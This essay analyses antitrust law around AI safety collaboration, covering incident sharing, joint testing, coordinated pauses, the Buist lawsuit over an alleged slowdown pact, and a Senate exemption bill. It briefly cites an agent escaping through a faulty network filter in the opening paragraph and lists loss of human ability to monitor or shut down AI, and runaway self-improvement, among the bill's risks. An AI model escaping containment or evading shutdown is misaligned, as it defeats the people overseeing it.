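Sharing incident data is fairly safe under antitrust law if developers stick to what went wrong. A report that an agent escaped through a faulty network filter helps other developers fix theirs. But if the report adds that the accident will delay the next model until March, rivals may feel less pressure to release their own. Felstead thinks incident sharing is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), he also sees some merit in the argument that a 2015 exemption for cybersecurity information already covers some safety research.

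OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Joint evaluations carry a little more antitrust risk if they involve unreleased models, because a tester can learn what a rival will soon sell. The companies could reduce that risk by letting an outside evaluator see both models and report only the safety results. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 also requires courts to apply the rule of reason to contracts for many kinds of joint research and testing. Partners that notify the government can limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages.

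The same statute covers the work of standards bodies, so a common test is not much riskier if the process is open and each developer is free to do more than the test requires. Allied Tube's conduct is the obvious thing to avoid. A standard becomes much more dangerous if the developers also agree not to release any model that fails it, because they have then agreed on a condition for selling, and a failed test works like a release delay.

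For release delays, the details matter more than for any other act on the list. Felstead compares four designs that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 for pausing when a model fails a test of dangerous abilities:

- **Voluntary pauses.** Each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. This carries little risk because nobody has agreed to anything.
- **A pausing agreement.** The developers sign a contract to stop work if a model fails. A court could condemn this outright as a limit on output.
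- **A shared auditor.** Each developer makes a separate contract with the same auditor, which tells all of them to pause if one fails. Felstead thinks the developers would have an arguable case for the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and the tests objective.
- **A legal requirement.** The government orders the pause, so companies that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

Each company would sign separately with the shared auditor, as in the California deal. But California had its own reasons to want cleaner cars, whereas the auditor would exist mainly to coordinate the developers. If every contract makes one company's pause depend on a rival's test, a judge could easily infer a single agreement among the companies.

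Felstead also points out that a pause works best if developers make firm commitments, notify one another, check compliance and punish anyone who cheats. Those same features would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Felstead reads the research statute as excluding agreements to restrict output, so on that reading it doesn't solve this problem.

An agreed limit on capability growth is probably somewhat riskier legally than a delay. Developers can tie a delay to one dangerous model and end it when they have fixed the problem, but a general limit would also restrain every later model. It would also clearly fall within the EU's ban on limiting technical development. Felstead puts both acts in the same category, so the difference between ranks 5 and 6 is small, and a brief limit could be legally safer than a delay with no end date.

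*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests that a professional body, like those for doctors and lawyers, could prohibit its members from building unsafe AI. A court might judge the ban under the rule of reason if it corrected a market failure and didn't directly affect prices or output, though the paper doesn't claim that the ban would survive that test. The proposal suits a rule against a specific unsafe practice, such as training without monitoring, better than a limit on model capabilities, because such a limit would directly affect output.

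The last act, an agreement not to exceed a minimum safeguard, carries the most risk because the companies could hardly claim that it makes anyone safer. They might say that it saves money or avoids confusing customers, as the German carmakers said that coordinated tanks would make refilling convenient. American and European authorities have both taken action against such agreements. A US court might still apply the rule of reason, since a limit on safeguards isn't strictly a limit on output, but the companies would have few benefits to weigh against the harm to competition.

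Felstead doesn't rank this last act. He calls a coordinated pause the form of safety collaboration most likely to raise antitrust concerns, which is consistent with placing it below an agreement to limit safety. But the two differ less legally than morally. If courts condemn both outright, developers that agree to slow down to prevent a catastrophe may be no better protected than those that agree to save money on safeguards.

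Antitrust law also leaves a large gap when developers reduce their safety testing without agreeing to do so. Five developers that secretly agree to cut their testing from eight weeks to two could face triple damages. If each makes the same cut after reading about the others' cuts, customers are just as badly off, but they have no case under section 1 of the Sherman Act without evidence of an agreement.

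## The lawsuit over the AI slowdown and the proposed exemptions

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They have asked the court to decide whether the companies' public calls for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Senators had already proposed a law that would make some agreements of this kind legal.

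### The subscribers' case

The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent everyone in the United States who does. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as users in Florida and California. They seek triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

Their main evidence is a series of public statements from four days in September.

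| Date | Statement | What the plaintiffs make of it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei's essay calls for an industry-wide slowdown | The offer |
| 12 September | Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind respond favourably | The acceptance |
| 14 September | Altman says OpenAI will not wait for an antitrust exemption | Proof of intent |
| 15 September | Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, says it has worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks | Confirmation |

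The plaintiffs write that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They also allege that the coordination began months earlier (Eastman, 2026, *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*).

News outlets do not appear to have reported any ruling in the case by early December 2026.

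### Did the companies agree to anything?

Lehane's statement is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence because he confirmed that three of the companies had been working together. Four executives could each praise an essay without speaking to one another. Lehane did not name SpaceXAI, so the case against it seems to depend more on Musk's public reply.

The plaintiffs still have to show what the companies agreed to do. Rivals can spend weeks comparing safety tests without discussing how fast to train their models. Amodei's plan also had several parts, including outside evaluators, so an executive who welcomed it had not necessarily accepted a limit on speed. Altman's reply was fairly vague. He welcomed a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements" and said OpenAI could "begin the work of providing this confidence" without an exemption, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit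 claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The companies' later conduct doesn't look much like a joint slowdown either. OpenAI's September pause began two days after the subscribers sued, but an accident prompted it. Anthropic had no accident before its November delay, but Amodei presented the delay as the company's own decision, and OpenAI did not match it.

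The plaintiffs also use Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver against the companies. They argue that asking for permission shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without it shows intent. The first claim is weaker than the second because a company that wants to obey the law would also ask whether a plan was legal, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to companies seeking an exemption.

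If the judge finds the allegations plausible enough to let the case continue, the plaintiffs could demand emails and meeting notes. Those records could show whether the companies discussed release dates or only safety tests.

### What subscribers may have lost

According to the plaintiffs, an agreement that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce" harms consumers because a slowdown reduces the value of a paid subscription. This theory is reasonable, because paying the same price for a worse model is much like paying more for the same model. Cancelling would not help subscribers if every major rival had slowed down too.

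Proving a loss would be much harder. The plaintiffs sued six days after Amodei's essay, a period for which a subscriber on a $20 monthly plan pays about $4. If the alleged agreement had already made the service 10 per cent less valuable, each subscriber would have lost 40 cents, or $1.20 after tripling. Over a year, the same reduction would cost each subscriber $24, or $72 after tripling, which comes to $720 million for 10 million subscribers. But the plaintiffs would need to show how good the models would have been without the agreement, which even the developers may not know.

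An injunction would be easier to justify because the plaintiffs could rely on a threatened loss and wouldn't have to calculate a past one. The judge would then have to write an order that stopped the companies from agreeing on pace but let them keep discussing safety.

OpenAI could also rely on the arbitration clause and class-action ban in its terms for individuals, and few people would arbitrate over $24. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a California federal judge refused to send ChatGPT users' claims against Microsoft to arbitration but dismissed their antitrust claim. The arbitration ruling gives subscribers some hope, though OpenAI, unlike Microsoft, would be relying on a contract with its own subscribers. The dismissal gives them less hope, but it is a poor guide to how a court would treat an alleged agreement between rivals because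 that suit concerned OpenAI's use of Microsoft's cloud.

### Safety as a defence

Stan points out that the plaintiffs do not accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns. The plaintiffs may not need to, because under the Supreme Court's engineers decision a court might refuse to consider the argument that competition itself is dangerous, however sincere the companies are. The companies are therefore safer arguing that they never agreed on speed than arguing that they had good reasons to agree.

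The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also claims to be defending safety. He told the Associated Press that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. He objects to the companies making this decision themselves, so a law that slowed AI just as much would presumably satisfy him. But he has to prove that his clients were injured because their chatbots improved too slowly. Some of the subscribers he wants to represent may prefer slower progress, and the companies could raise this when the court decides whether one class can include them all.

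### What the antitrust agencies have said

Developers have had less official guidance since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines dated from 2000 and did not mention AI, but they explained how the agencies would assess a joint project. In February 2026 the agencies began a joint inquiry into replacing them and asked for public comments. RAND, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute and several other organisations asked for guidance on AI security, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

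The agencies had issued no guidance when that article appeared, after the Senate bill was introduced in July. Antitrust experts were still calling for guidance in November.

The official reaction to Amodei's request was mostly hostile. Three days after his essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that sought new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had described only a narrow waiver.

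Officials have not ruled out some kinds of cooperation. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a top US official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. In April 2026 the Trump administration had also promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. American developers accuse Chinese companies of using distillation to copy their models' abilities cheaply.

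### Senator Schiff's bill

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July, with support from one House member of each party. Under the bill, antitrust law would not apply when companies exchange information or assistance about certain AI risks, or when they agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing, release or use of AI to reduce those risks.

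The bill covers six risks:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, with serious effects on security or public health.
- People become much less able to monitor, control or shut down an AI system.
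- AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above.
- Somebody gains unauthorised access to AI and creates such a risk, or does so on behalf of one of the four countries.

The bill would therefore cover a slowdown meant to keep self-improving AI under control, for example, but not one meant to protect jobs.

Suppose two developers fear that their next models could help an attacker shut down a power grid, and they want to hold both back for 60 days. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice identifying the risk and describing the proposed restriction, but they would not need the department's approval.

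If a subscriber sued, the developers would have to show that they had probably acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. Under the bill's definition, no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action could serve other purposes. If emails showed that one developer had also wanted 60 days to finish a data centre, a court might reject the defence, and the developers could again face triple damages.

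The companies would not have to show that 60 days was the shortest delay that would work, or that the benefit outweighed the harm to customers. If they proved their purpose, the department could stop them only by showing that the delay was likely to increase the overall risk from AI. A delay that greatly harmed customers and made the world only very slightly safer could therefore remain legal.

The express limits are stricter for sharing information than for slowing down. Companies could not use the information exemption to fix prices, divide markets, organise a boycott or exchange price information, but these limits do not apply to agreed delays. Two developers that limited where each could release its models might in effect divide a market, although they would still have to prove that safety was their only real purpose.

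Customers might not know that a delay resulted from an agreement, because the department would have to keep the companies' notices secret. Secrecy makes sense when a notice describes how to attack a power grid, but it leaves the department as the main check on abuse. The bill could instead have required the companies to publish the length of the delay and keep the technical details private.

The bill would not have protected the agreement alleged in *Buist* unless the companies had given notice before starting. It also would not change European law, so Article 101 would still apply.

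Congress could also have enacted Schiff and Banks's idea through the annual defence bill. Senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in that bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But Congress had enacted no exemption by the time the subscribers sued in September.

### A waiver, guidance or a new law

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them through a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". That waiver would not by itself let developers agree on a common pace, which he also wanted. The Senate bill covers both the talks and such an agreement.

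| | What it would protect | Could it defeat a subscriber's lawsuit? | Would it allow an agreed slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiver | Certain safety conversations | Only if Congress gave it legal force | Not as he described it |
| Agency guidance, as CEI and RAND want | Cooperation the agencies say they accept | No | Only if the agencies chose to accept it, and private suits could continue |
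| An agency's opinion on one project | The project described in the request | No | Only if the agency accepted it, and private suits could continue |
| The Senate bill | Information, assistance and delays aimed at six risks | Yes, if the companies prove their purpose | Yes, after notice to the Justice Department |

*Buist* shows why the third column matters. Even if the Justice Department and the FTC had published a favorable policy before September, the four subscribers could still have sued. The policy might have influenced the judge but would not have been binding.

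The Senate bill follows a precedent from cybersecurity. In 2014 the agencies found that companies were reluctant to warn one another about cyber threats because lawyers had told them it might raise antitrust concerns. The agencies published a statement that April to reassure them, and Congress added a statutory exemption 20 months later. Just Security suggests that the statute made the law much clearer but may not have changed it greatly. An exemption for slowdowns would go further, because it would probably legalise agreements that courts might otherwise condemn outright.

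In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that developers already have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests, and that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection. One is to ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion on a planned project, but Just Security objects that the answer often takes months. If engineers discover a flaw that also affects a rival's model, criminals may exploit it long before the opinion arrives.

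### Who opposes an exemption, and why

Two Republican senators rejected the idea of an antitrust exemption for AI companies at a hearing on 15 September, according to a Politico report reproduced in Mark's *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (2026). Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let three or four of the most powerful companies in history "collude together". Ted Cruz accused their chief executives of using warnings of disaster to "lock in our monopoly status", and suggested that companies about to destroy the world should simply stop.

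Cruz's suggestion does not address the risk that a company that stops alone will only give a rival the lead. Hawley's fear is better founded, because companies that meet to discuss the pace of training will learn a lot about one another's plans and may find it easier to avoid competing in other ways.

Ferguson said that companies asking for regulation wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that also seeking an exemption made the request more suspicious. A slowdown among the leaders would not entrench them by itself, because a start-up outside the agreement could use the time to catch up. It could entrench them if regulation also held back the start-up, or if the leaders wrote safety standards that only a rich company could meet. The Senate bill imposes no rules on companies outside the agreement, so Ferguson's objection applies more to Amodei's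 wider plans for regulation than to the bill.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse". They propose a way to structure safety talks between developers until Washington shows "real leadership", but their position rules out letting developers set the terms of their own exemption.

Most contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November debate also opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted agency guidance instead. One argued that guidance is easier to amend or withdraw than a statute, which matters when the technology changes every few months. Another thought a standards organisation could handle safety under existing law. A third preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to prevent the risks themselves. At least one would accept an exemption or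 guidance for explicit coordination, to avoid a "slippery slope".

The Chamber chose the contributors, so the balance of opinion may not be typical of antitrust experts. The guidance they prefer could reassure engineers who want to exchange test results, but a developer considering an agreed slowdown would still have to worry about a lawsuit like *Buist*.

### Has fear of antitrust law stopped cooperation?

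The best evidence is testimony from Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Just Security quotes him as saying that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns.

Meserole's testimony is more useful than a general complaint about legal uncertainty because he identified a particular conversation that hadn't happened and was in a position to know. A joint response could also help, since each developer sees only the suspicious accounts on its own service, and a copier that spreads its requests across three companies may look harmless to all of them. Meserole said that distillation had helped reduce American models' lead over foreign ones from 12–18 months to 4–6 months,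 though his testimony can't establish how much of that lead a joint response would have saved.

His members also have a commercial reason to want an exemption here, since distillation creates cheaper competitors. The companies would have gained from discussing distillation, so their reluctance to do so is good evidence that their lawyers are cautious. It is weaker evidence that the law prevents cooperation that would require the companies to give something up.

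Other testimony is less specific. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have called for government action for years, suggesting that antitrust concerns are a barrier. At off-the-record events, employees often cite their lawyers' caution as a central reason for limited collaboration. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI predicted that legal teams would block most contact between ordinary employees at rival companies without guidance or a safe harbour (a defined set of actions that the law protects). Felstead likewise thinks the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial collaboration.

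The people making this case often have a stake in it. The Just Security article discloses that its writers developed a similar legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill. The article also concedes that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Antitrust law doesn't explain, for example, why SpaceXAI has not joined the Frontier Model Forum when its competitors have.

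Developers have also cooperated without an exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and the forum's members already share some safety information. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for a change in the law, and Lehane's statement suggests that it had not waited. All four companies sued in *Buist* signed the White House Accord eleven days later, which includes a promise of regular meetings.

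None of that cooperation publicly committed a company to slow down. Legal doubt is likely to matter more when rivals would have to accept a delay together. For instance, the government's voluntary review of new models lasts 30 days, although officials reportedly considered 90. A developer that offered 90 days alone could reach the market 60 days after a rival that offered 30. Two developers could remove that disadvantage by both promising 90 days, but their lawyers would have good reason to treat the promise as an agreement to restrict output.

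Nobody has shown that developers would make such a promise if it were legal. Congress could ask them, in confidence, for the proposals their lawyers had rejected, with the date and reason for each. If these included detailed plans for joint delays, the case for the second half of the Senate bill would be much stronger. Agency guidance or a narrower exemption might be enough if the companies had only wanted to share information about distillation.
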